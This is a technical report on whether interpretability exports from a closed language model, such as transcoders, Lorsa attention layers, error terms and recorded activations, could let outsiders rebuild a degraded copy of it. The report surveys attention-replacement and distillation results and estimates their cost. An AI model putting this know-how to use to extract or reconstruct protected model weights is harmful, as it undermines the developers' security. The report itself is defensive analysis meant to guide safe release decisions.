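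### The 98.7% figure for Qwen 3

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher agreement rate. It studies software that lets a chatbot store facts between conversations, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on four Qwen 3 models. The replacement agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6 and 14 billion parameter models, and on 97.3% for the 4 and 8 billion parameter models. KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

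There are good reasons to doubt that these were ordinary full replacements. If they were, they would be nearly perfect copies of the original, at least on these prompts.

Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the replacement in this test included error terms, which add back whatever each transcoder got wrong. They trace features using a local replacement model, which has error terms and frozen attention and so matches the original exactly, apart from rounding. If they used the same model for the agreement test, the figure is almost no evidence of how good the transcoders are.

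The numbers fit this explanation. Each model was tested on 150 prompts, so 98.7% agreement means two disagreements and 97.3% means four. Rounding could easily cause that many when two tokens are nearly tied. The KL divergences are also suspiciously small. Replacing only the last MLP layer of CLIP gave a KL divergence of 0.007 to 0.010, several times what Mao and colleagues report for replacing every MLP layer in language models of up to 40 layers. The comparison is loose because CLIP predicts different things, but compounding errors should make a full replacement worse than a single-layer one.

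The test is narrow, even for a replacement with no error terms. Each prompt asks the model to extract a fact, decide what to do with a stored one, or answer a question from memory. For decisions about a stored fact, the instructions allow only four options: add, update, delete or do nothing. Each prompt ends partway through a structured reply, and the test checks only the next token, so a model could do well and still write poor paragraphs.

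An exported set of transcoders wouldn't include error terms, because computing them for a new prompt requires running the original MLPs. Mao and colleagues could settle this by repeating the test without the error terms. Until somebody does, the 98.7% result shouldn't count as evidence that transcoders can replace a language model's MLPs.

### A partial replacement in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports results with and without error terms for FLUX.1 [schnell], an open model that generates an image from a text prompt. The model starts from random noise and runs the same network four times, removing some of the noise each time. The first 19 of the network's 57 blocks have separate MLPs for text and image. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP in 16 of these 19 blocks, 32 transcoders in all.

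They ran these 32 transcoders together on 512 prompts, with attention working as usual and no error terms. They then compared the vectors that the original model and the replacement produced just before conversion to pixels. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The images kept the overall composition, object placement and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

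When Mazur and colleagues added the error terms back and froze attention, similarity rose to between 0.985 and almost exactly 1. They made this change in only one of the four runs at a time, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. The lowest value came from changing the first run, because the remaining three could amplify small rounding errors. This supports the suspicion about Qwen 3, since it shows that rounding alone can make a replacement with error terms drift slightly from the original.

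The FLUX result doesn't show what a full replacement would do, because 41 of the model's 57 blocks kept their original MLPs. It is also hard to apply to language models, because an image with the wrong texture on a wall is still usable, but a program with a few wrong characters may not run.

### Training the transcoders to work together

Besides matching each layer's output, researchers can train the replacement as a whole to match the original's predictions, by fine-tuning the full set end to end. A typical loss is

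KL(p‖q) + β(‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + ‖y₂ − ŷ₂‖² + …) + sparsity penalty

where *p* is the original's next-token distribution, *q* is the replacement's, and β sets how much weight the layer-by-layer errors get. For each batch of text, the researchers run the original to get *p* and the replacement to get *q*. They then work backwards through the replacement to find how each transcoder contributed to the difference. They adjust the transcoders and leave the attention layers alone. Each transcoder now trains on the distorted inputs it will receive in use, so it can learn to compensate for errors in earlier layers.

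Most of the evidence on how much KL fine-tuning helps comes from sparse autoencoders. Adam Karvonen's *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) added a KL term for only the last 25 million training tokens, which removed 20–50% of the increase in loss that the autoencoder caused. An increase of 0.10, for example, would fall to between 0.05 and 0.08. The gain might be larger for a full set of transcoders, because there is more compounded error to correct, but nobody appears to have published a measurement.

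In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite each of a model's weight matrices as the product of two mostly zero matrices. For a single matrix, this works without any training on predictions. Errors accumulated here too when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer OpenAI model, so they fine-tuned the nonzero entries on cross-entropy loss to counter them. They report that the full replacement was still useful for tracing the model's computation after fine-tuning.

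The choice of fine-tuning loss matters for an export because KL divergence trains the replacement to match the original's predictions, including its mistakes, while cross-entropy loss trains it to predict text better, whether or not it becomes more like the original. Cross-entropy loss also requires no predictions from the original.

A set with the same number of features might therefore agree with the original model more than 50% of the time after end-to-end fine-tuning, so a developer who receives an export request should ask whether the researchers did any. Fine-tuning could also make the features a worse guide to the original model, because a transcoder can learn to cancel errors from earlier layers, which the original MLP never did.

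### From single tokens to long answers

Agreement on one token is weak evidence that a replacement can write a working program or a sound argument. If a replacement agrees with the original on each token with probability *a*, independently of the other tokens, it reproduces an *n*-token answer exactly with probability *aⁿ*.

| Agreement per token | 20 tokens (a sentence) | 200 tokens (a few paragraphs) | 2,000 tokens (a long report) |
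|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | practically zero | practically zero |
| 90% | 12% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

The independence assumption is wrong in practice because disagreements cluster at the hard tokens. Long stretches of text are so predictable that almost any competent model would agree on them. For the same average agreement rate, real answers would therefore match word for word more often than the table suggests.

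The replacement's answer can differ from the original's and still be right. If the original begins "The capital is Paris" and the replacement begins "Paris is the capital", they disagree on the first token but both are correct. Capability depends on how often the replacement goes wrong at tokens where a mistake spoils the answer. Suppose a 200-token program has 20 such tokens. A replacement that gets each of them right with probability 90% writes a working program 12% of the time, and one that gets each right with probability 99% does so 82% of the time.

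Errors can also compound across tokens when the replacement writes an answer. In the published agreement tests, it predicts one token from text it didn't write. When it writes an answer, each token it chooses becomes part of its input, so an odd choice early on can lead to further errors. Long reasoning is probably the most vulnerable, since a model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. However, models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and nobody knows how much of that ability a full replacement would keep.

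### From loss to training compute

Another measure of the damage is how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. Loss falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, so any increase in loss corresponds to some reduction in compute.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they substituted its output for the real activations, the loss was what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

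The reason the loss of compute is so large is that the relationship is very flat. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, which is close to what OpenAI researchers measured for early language models. Cutting compute by a factor of ten then raises the loss by only 12%. Working in the other direction, if the loss rises by a factor *r*, the equivalent share of the original compute is

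r⁻²⁰

For the plain transcoder in Pythia 160M, *r* is 1.0123 and the equivalent share is 78%, so a loss increase of only 1.2% corresponds to losing about a fifth of the training compute. If replacing the MLP in each of the model's 12 layers raised the loss by the same factor, and errors in one layer didn't amplify those in others, the total increase would be about 16% and the equivalent share about 5%. These figures are rough because the true exponent differs between model families.

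A low percentage should only partly reassure a developer, because leading models cost so much to train that a model equivalent to 5% or 10% of one could still be valuable. The conversion also only matches average loss on text, and models with equal loss may have different strengths. For example, a large model with damaged MLPs might still have unusual knowledge that a small, undamaged model never learned, but make more mistakes in simple sentences.

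### The missing benchmark scores

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, such as exam questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Nobody appears to have published such scores for a language model whose MLP layers were all replaced by transcoders, with no error terms. The closest results are the image classification and protein tests, which used small models on much simpler tasks.

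We can't infer a replacement's benchmark score from how often it agrees with the original, because the effect of disagreement depends heavily on the kind of benchmark. If the original scores 90% on an exam with four options per question, a replacement that picks the same option half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random scores about 47%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The same rate of agreement would ruin performance on a programming task, where the model has to get many tokens right in a row.

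The developer could measure how much behaviour survives before exporting anything. The secure environment already holds the original model and the finished transcoders, so running the replacement on a few standard benchmarks would take little compute compared with training the transcoders. It would be best to include at least one test that requires long answers, and to test the replacement both before and after a short end-to-end fine-tune, since a recipient with access to suitable attention layers might be able to fine-tune it too.

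## Which parts of the original model does the replacement still need?

The replacement model needs every part of the original except the MLP layers. A full set of transcoders can't produce a token on its own because it can't turn text into vectors, move information between tokens, or turn the final vector into a prediction.

### One forward pass

The table lists the steps a replacement model takes to process the prompt "The capital of France is" and shows which parts someone with only the exported files would have. The three middle steps repeat in every block.

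| Step | Component | Exported? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into tokens and look up a starting vector for each | Tokenizer and token embeddings | No |
| Rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it | Normalisation weights | No |
| Bring information about "capital" and "France" to the position of "is" | Attention layers | No |
| Process the combined information at each position | MLP layers | Yes, as transcoders |
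| Convert the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary | Final normalisation and output matrix | No |

The recipient cannot run a transcoder without the embeddings (first row), because there would be no residual stream vector to give it as input.

If the recipient got everything in the table except the attention layers, the model would run and produce a token, but the prediction would be nearly useless because it would depend only on the last token of the prompt. At the position of "is", the residual stream starts as the vector for "is", and each transcoder adds something that depends only on what is already at that position. The model would therefore make the same prediction for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is".

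### The two halves of an attention head

An attention head has one pair of matrices, query and key, that determines which positions it reads from. It has another pair, value and output, that determines what it copies from them. If *xᵢ* is the vector at the current position and *xⱼ* the vector at an earlier one, then

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

output at i = Aᵢ₁OVx₁ + Aᵢ₂OVx₂ + … + AᵢᵢOVxᵢ

The *A*s are the shares that make up the attention pattern. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give shares of about 79%, 11% and 11%. If a different prompt gives scores of 0, 2 and 0, the head reads mostly from the second position instead.

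When the attention pattern is fixed, the attention output is a weighted sum of the input vectors multiplied by fixed matrices, so it is easy to trace. The query-key computation, which determines the pattern, is harder to trace because it multiplies the vectors at two positions together and then normalizes the resulting scores across positions with a softmax.

### The local replacement model

The local replacement model avoids the query-key half by reusing attention patterns from the original. Researchers build one for a single prompt as follows:

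1. They run the original on the prompt and save its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which normalisation divided each vector.
2. They run the transcoders on the original's MLP inputs and subtract the results from the saved MLP outputs. This gives an error term for each layer at each token.
3. They run the model again with transcoders instead of MLPs, add the saved error terms, and use the saved patterns and divisors instead of computing new ones.

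The local replacement model's output matches the original's because the error terms cancel the transcoders' mistakes. Suppose an MLP's output is (4, 1) and the transcoder's is (3, 1.5). The error term is (1, −0.5), and adding it to the transcoder's output gives (4, 1). The match would be exact even if the transcoder were worthless and always returned zero, because the error term would then be (4, 1).

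*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input. Suppose that on another prompt the MLP's output is (0, 2) and the transcoder's is (0.5, 2). Adding the old error term gives (1.5, 1.5), which is further from the MLP's output than the transcoder's output was by itself. Reusing the old attention patterns would also cause errors, because the model would read from the positions where the useful words were in the old prompt.

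The right values for a new prompt come from running the original model on it, which the recipient of an export can't do. Even for the old prompt, the saved values aren't enough, because the local replacement model still uses the original's attention value and output matrices to carry information between positions.

Researchers could export the saved error terms for a few chosen prompts. For a ten-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B, these would come to about 600,000 numbers (10 tokens × 26 layers × a width of 2,304). Adding them to the transcoders' outputs would give the exact MLP outputs on that prompt. A handful of prompts would disclose little, but a large collection could be used to train a better imitation.

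### Error nodes

Researchers use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model made a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs have nodes for the input tokens, active features, possible output tokens and errors. Each error node represents the part of one MLP layer's output at one token that the transcoders did not reproduce.

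Error nodes influence later nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them. If a feature for "refuse this request" gets most of its input from an error node, a researcher can tell that the original MLP computed something important there, but not what it computed or which words prompted it. Lindsey and colleagues report that errors are often so common that researchers can't trace the important steps.

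Fine-tuning a full set of GPT-2 skip transcoders end to end, which was meant to make the error nodes less important, brought the replacement's outputs closer to the original model's. KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, or by about 40%. But the replacement became slightly less useful for explaining the model's behaviour, because the share of influence that could be traced back to the input without passing through an error node fell from 72.3% to 70.5%.

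### Abilities that run through attention patterns

Some abilities depend on which token positions the model's attention reads from, so even a perfect imitation of the MLPs wouldn't contain them. Ameisen and colleagues give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one example, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". Researchers call this induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it. In the standard account, one head first copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", another head uses that information to attend to "Sally" and copies it.

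The attribution graph for this prompt shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word rather than another, because the local replacement model reuses the original model's attention patterns.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, revisited the prompt using a method for explaining attention scores. They found that the relevant heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of those heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

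Haiku learned in training which names tend to follow "Aunt", and transcoders could well capture some of that. But it had to find this particular aunt's name in the prompt, and an MLP layer at the second "Aunt" has no access to information from the first sentence unless attention brings it over.

The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B, and the graph again gives only the empty explanation that the answer came from the "B" in the question. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on the correct option and played a crucial role. Kamath and colleagues then found heads that tend to read from whichever option these features mark as correct, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When they suppressed the features on option B and added them to another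 option, Haiku's answer changed.

An exported set might therefore contain features that mark 1945 as correct, but nothing that moves that choice to the position where the model answers. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use the set as a model, since multiple-choice questions are a common test of knowledge.

Attention can also do some of the checking itself. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found some heads that read strongly from "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others that do so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. Attention therefore does more than fetch facts for the MLPs to process, contrary to the common view, and a replacement for the MLPs still needs the original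 attention weights for some of this checking.

### What the files reveal without attention

Someone with only the transcoders can still work out how strongly one feature acts on another at the same token. Ameisen and colleagues call this the virtual weight. To get it, they add up the vectors that the earlier feature writes before the later feature's layer and take the dot product with the later feature's encoder:

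virtual weight = (d₁ + d₂ + …) · e

Suppose a CLT feature writes (1, 0) at layer 2 and (0.5, 1) at layer 3, and a feature at layer 4 has the encoder (2, 1). The two writes sum to (1.5, 1), so the virtual weight is (1.5, 1) · (2, 1) = 4. All these numbers come from the exported files, though in a real model normalisation also rescales the effect by an amount that depends on the prompt.

These virtual weights can reveal parts of the model's method. In Haiku, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feed features for "the sum ends in 5", which is part of how the model adds. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues mapped the virtual weights among 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition.

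Most of the full map is much harder to read, because unrelated features can have large virtual weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues checked which connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together. They reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. That measure comes from running the original model on a lot of text, so a recipient would need the researchers to export it too.

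If the recipient knows the output matrix, they can also find which tokens each feature promotes by taking the dot product of the feature's output with each token's vector. One feature in the addition study promotes numbers starting with 95. This method works best for features in later layers, because fewer layers remain before the model's output. Keeping the output matrix secret may not hide these associations, because researchers commonly publish each feature's description with a list of the tokens it most promotes.

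The files can reveal a good deal about what the model represents and how some of its features connect. Connections between tokens are missing because computing them requires the attention matrices.

### Replacing attention as well

Researchers want readable substitutes for attention for the same reason they want them for MLPs. If they develop substitutes for attention, they could ask to export those too.

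In early work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate one of a model's attention layers (*Progress on Attention*). Some of the heads were interpretable, but the team ran into training problems it couldn't solve, and concluded that the approach could probably work but wouldn't be easy.

Multitoken transcoders, in which each feature moves between positions using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, were more successful. The ones trained on an 18-layer model had 100,000 features. When each feature could use only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that the original spreads a single attention behaviour over several heads. This design is less of an export problem, because a multitoken transcoder uses the original's attention patterns and can't run without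 the original's queries and keys.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, computes its own attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Each head reads a single number from every earlier position, averages those numbers using its attention pattern, and writes the result in one fixed direction. Training minimises the squared distance between Lorsa's output and the original layer's. Groups of heads share their query and key matrices to save parameters.

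| Per layer | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of Lorsa query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Over the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole original model. He et al. trained each set on a modest 800 million tokens. Most of the heads ended up inactive, so much of that size is wasted.

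Individual Lorsa heads can be very specific. When Llama is given "36+62=", three heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate attribution graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists Lorsa layers with about 16,000 heads, 64 of them active per token. The graphs include attention nodes, and users can see which pairs of features made a head read from a given position.

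The announcement doesn't report how often the complete replacement model agrees with Qwen when it runs without error terms. Work by Kamath and colleagues gives some reason to expect a low figure. They tried multitoken transcoders and sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, but with both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on autoencoders that read the residual stream at every layer, which explain the original model's attention but don't replace it.

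### What exporting attention would change

Adding Lorsa layers to the export would remove the developer's strongest protection. The recipient would then lack only the tokenizer, the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the output matrix. These are lookup tables and scaling factors that don't move information between tokens. A developer should treat a request for both transcoders and Lorsa layers as a request to export a degraded version of the model.

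Lorsa files might also disclose the original attention weights. A group of Lorsa heads that share queries and keys looks very much like one original head. He and colleagues found that the groups don't simply learn to copy the original's queries and keys, which is somewhat reassuring. But *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a training recipe that initializes Lorsa's query and key matrices from the original's and also changes other starting values. The recipe sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction, so researchers have good reason to use it. A developer should ask whether they did, because the finished file might still resemble the original weights.

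Kamath and colleagues' method involves much smaller exports. It splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position doing the reading and one at the position it might read from. If *u* and *v* are the directions of two active features, and *a* and *b* are their activations, the pair contributes

a × b × (Qu) · (Kv)

A list of the largest contributions on a few prompts reveals little about *Q* and *K*, but a table of (Qu) · (Kv) for every pair of features can reveal QᵀK, the matrix that determines every attention score the head computes. In a toy model with two features whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the table's four entries are the four entries of QᵀK. A real model has many more features than dimensions, so anyone who had the table and the feature directions could probably solve for QᵀK.

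A developer could therefore let researchers export the transcoders and the attention contributions for the prompts they write about, but keep Lorsa layers and complete feature-pair tables inside the secure environment. Other groups could check most claims about individual features and follow the published examples, but they would need access to the environment to test a new prompt.

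## Could further training supply the missing attention?

Further training might supply the missing attention, but nobody appears to have published a test with exported transcoders. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that replace a trained model's attention layers and keep its original MLP layers. These experiments often recover most of the model's quality with little training, but nearly all of them use the original model as a teacher. Someone who has only the exported files can't run that model.

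### Retraining attention from scratch

The closest published test is a side experiment by Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*. They copied all of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, except the attention layers, which they set to random values. They then trained the copy on 5 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion for Phi-1.5 itself.

The copy learned to match some or all of the original's attention patterns, attention-layer outputs, and next-token probabilities. The table shows average scores on six tests of common sense and language understanding.

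| What the copy learned to match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities only | 59.9 |
| Attention outputs only | 63.1 |
| Attention outputs, then probabilities | 64.3 |
| Attention patterns, then outputs, then probabilities | 64.9 |
| Original Phi-1.5 | 64.9 |

With all three targets, the new attention layers were as good as the old ones on these tests. With probabilities alone, the copy recovered about 86% of the original's margin over random guessing, which would score about 29.

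The main experiment replaced attention with Mamba-2, a state-space layer. Ordinary attention uses every earlier token, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. A state-space layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. Linear attention, another common replacement, works similarly. Researchers replace attention with these layers so that models take less compute to run.

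After 3 billion tokens of training, the converted model scored 62.6. A Mamba-2 model of similar size, trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens, scored 59.6. Copying parts from Phi-1.5 and using it as a teacher therefore replaced a great deal of training, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. An outsider would have only an approximation of the copied parts.

The converted model also failed badly on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, which the averages don't show. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model got 24.2% right, compared with 41.8% for Phi-1.5 and 25% for guessing. It failed plausibly because multiple-choice questions depend heavily on attention, as in the Haiku example. Later conversions did much better on MMLU, so the failure isn't inevitable.

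### Converting larger models

Early conversions needed a lot of training. Goldstein and colleagues list one from 2024 that used 100 billion tokens and kept only 22% of the original model's margin over guessing on MMLU. Their method kept 92% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using at most 700 million tokens. They copied the original attention weights wherever the new layers had a matching part. They then trained the new layers to match the original's attention outputs, and finally trained the whole model to match the original's probabilities.

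Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, also reused attention weights as a starting point and kept the MLPs fixed in the first stage of training. Unlike Goldstein and colleagues, they matched only the original's outputs, both the text it had written and the probabilities it gave to each token. Quality fell as they replaced more of the attention. On MT-Bench, which scores chat answers out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 8.0, the version that kept half its attention layers about 7.3, and the version that kept none 5.6.

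Long reasoning has been the hardest ability to preserve. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that the best earlier conversion they tested averaged only 21.6% on mathematics problems. Converted models can drift into repetitive or unrelated text because training never showed them how to recover from their own mistakes. Raje and colleagues therefore added a training stage in which the converted model writes its own answers and the original supplies its probabilities for every token. Their models averaged 67.6% and 72.2%, or 83% and 93% of the originals' scores. They also kept a quarter of the original attention layers, which made the task easier.

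| Original model | Attention layers replaced | Training tokens | Test | Original score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (Bick and colleagues) | All | 3 billion | Average of six tests | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B (Wang and colleagues) | All | 20 billion | MT-Bench | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Goldstein and colleagues) | All | up to 700 million | MMLU | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Goldstein and colleagues) | All | up to 700 million | MMLU | 83.4 | 77.5 |
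| Qwen3-4B (Raje and colleagues) | 27 of 36 | 3 billion | MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 |
| MiMo-7B (Raje and colleagues) | 27 of 36 | 3 billion | MATH-500 | 97.0 | 93.8 |

Image models show a similar pattern. Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, replaced all the attention in DeiT, a family of image classifiers, with Mamba layers. They kept the other parts and trained the new layers for 200 passes through the data, then the whole model for another 100. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4% in the smallest model, but fell from 79.8% to 79.3% in the middle one and from 81.8% to 80.5% in the largest. The conversion took 300 passes in total, as many as DeiT's original training.

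The gap grew with size in DeiT, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more points on MMLU than the 7-billion-parameter one. These results are slightly reassuring for a developer with a very large model, but the largest DeiT has only 86 million parameters and the Qwen result is a single comparison.

### What an outsider would lack

All of these experiments started with the original model's exact MLP layers, and the language experiments also kept its embeddings and output matrix. An outsider would have only transcoders, which gave 50% agreement on moderately hard prompts in the 18-layer model even with the original attention. Newly trained attention might learn to compensate for some of the transcoders' errors, so agreement could exceed 50%, but it would have to learn from a distorted residual stream.

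Most of the experiments also used the original model's internal activations as training targets. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) trains each new layer on the inputs and outputs of the attention layer it replaces. *LT2* (2026) converts a model that runs its layers several times, and starts by matching attention outputs for 100 million tokens. When Goldstein and colleagues skipped this stage, the converted model was much worse, and longer training didn't close the gap.

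This gives a developer a strong reason to keep recorded activations inside the secure environment, even if it releases the transcoders. An outsider could get the training targets they lack from a large file of those activations.

A closed model's API would give an outsider weaker training targets. In Phi-1.5, matching probabilities alone recovered 86% of the margin over guessing, but the copy learned from the full distribution over tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position. A single sampled token carries much less information. Raje and colleagues' last stage would be even harder to reproduce, because it needs the original model's probabilities for text that the new model wrote.

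Some of the experiments also reused the original model's attention weights. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. The original model had a perplexity of 2.02. When Mamba layers replaced all of its attention, the perplexity was 3.36 if those layers started from the original attention weights and 18.2 if they started from random weights. These runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so more training would probably have narrowed the gap.

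Goldstein and colleagues also tried starting without the original attention weights. The results were "consistently worse yet surprisingly reasonable", which they take as a sign that factual knowledge sits mainly in the MLPs. This is the most worrying finding for a developer, because exported transcoders imitate those layers. But the test still used the original MLPs, with the original model as the teacher.

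It's also unclear whether the new attention could learn to work with a fixed set of transcoders. When Bick and colleagues froze everything except the new Mamba layers, the average score fell by only 1.3 points, but Goldstein and colleagues found that freezing the MLPs and embeddings made their model significantly worse. In short runs by Wang and colleagues, freezing the MLPs helped a lot, with a perplexity of 3.36 compared with 66.7 when they weren't frozen. If the transcoders did have to change, training would need much more memory, and the transcoders could lose some of what they had copied from the original.

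### Training without the original as a teacher

Two experiments come closer to the outsider's position because they trained new attention without any guidance from the original.

In *Reaching Every Position Without Searching*, Takashita (2026) replaced some of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B with layers in which each position reads from one earlier position at a fixed distance, regardless of the text, and froze the rest of the model. After 2,000 steps of ordinary training on text, Takashita compared the model's loss in bits per character (lower is better) with that of a control that trained the same number of original attention layers on the same text.

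| Layers replaced | Loss with new layers | Loss with original attention, also trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.704 | 3.667 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 3.691 | 3.555 | 0.136 |
| 6 | 3.701 | 3.475 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 3.732 | 3.306 | 0.426 |
| 12 | 3.844 | 3.100 | 0.744 |

Replacing two layers barely raised the loss relative to the control, but the gap grew quickly as more layers were replaced. Much of that growth came from the control, which improved as Takashita trained more of its attention layers. Replacing 12 layers raised the loss only about 0.09 above the untouched model's 3.751. This is weak evidence about full replacement, because at least 16 original attention layers remained in every test, the new layers couldn't select what to read, and Takashita ran each setting only once, on a small collection of text.

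In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a full replacement in image classifiers. They copied the MLPs from a trained model, added randomly initialized linear attention layers, and trained the result on labelled images. On every dataset they tried, this model was far more accurate than one initialized entirely at random. The copied MLPs provided most of the benefit of the original's training, but the new model matched the original only when it was also trained on the original's attention outputs.

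Exact MLPs can give new attention layers a big head start even without a teacher model, at least in image models. Nobody has shown how much of that head start would remain if transcoders replaced the MLPs. Language models are also a harder case, because an image classifier only has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and its training data provides the correct one.

Training on ordinary text doesn't push the new model to behave like the closed one. The transcoders might preserve some of the closed model's knowledge, but the new attention could use it quite differently. Text written by the closed model would be better training data, though an outsider could use the same text to train an ordinary open model instead.

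### What it might cost

The published conversions are cheap. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that converting their 72-billion-parameter model cost less than $2,000, with the two main stages taking about 62 hours on eight data-centre chips. Wang and colleagues converted half the attention layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in less than five days on eight older chips.

Training attention around a large set of transcoders would take more compute per token, because the transcoders also have to be run. For the larger Gemma 3 27B set, running the encoders takes about 174 billion operations per token, and training the roughly 5.5 billion parameters outside the MLPs takes about 33 billion more. At the chip speed in Ameisen and colleagues' estimates, training on 3 billion tokens would take about 340 H100-hours. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 115,000, which is close to the rough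 estimate for training Haiku's CLT.

Nobody knows where in that range the real figure would fall, or whether any amount of training on text would recover most of the original's ability. The lower figure is very optimistic because it depends on an outsider matching the efficiency of researchers who had the original as a teacher. But a well-funded company could afford even the higher figure, so a developer shouldn't rely on compute costs to protect an exported set.

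### Borrowing attention from another model

An outsider might take attention from an open model instead of training it from scratch. This would almost certainly fail if the two models were unrelated, because they store information in different directions of the residual stream.

Suppose the closed model represents "France" as (1, 0) and the open model represents it as (0, 1). An attention head from the open model detects France using the second coordinate, which is zero in the closed model's vector. Neither arrangement is better, because swapping two coordinates everywhere in a model, and rearranging all its weights to match, leaves every output unchanged. Training therefore doesn't favor either one, and two models can end up with different arrangements. They may also differ in width and number of layers.

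Researchers can sometimes translate between two models' coordinates by model stitching, in which they join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train a simple connecting layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found that image networks of the same design could often be joined this way with little loss of accuracy, even when they had been trained by very different methods.

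That result shows that separately trained networks can learn compatible information, but it doesn't solve the outsider's problem. Stitching joins two working halves at one point, whereas borrowed attention would need a translation into and out of every attention layer. A model with 62 layers would need 124 translations, and errors in each would affect the next. The outsider also couldn't train the translations on the closed model's activations, because producing those activations requires the missing attention.

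The situation is very different if the two models are related. Companies usually make a chat model by training a base model further, which often barely changes its internal coordinates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on one version of a model and tested them on the other. The autoencoders transferred well between the two versions of Mistral 7B and of a small Qwen model, but not between those of Gemma 1 2B, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee transfer.

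If a company built its closed model by fine-tuning an open one, outsiders can already download attention layers, embeddings and an output matrix that probably fit the exported transcoders. They could run the combination without training anything. How closely it would match the closed model depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the attention layers, which the company can measure. The same risk arises if the company later publishes the weights of a closely related model, since it can't take back transcoders it has already released.

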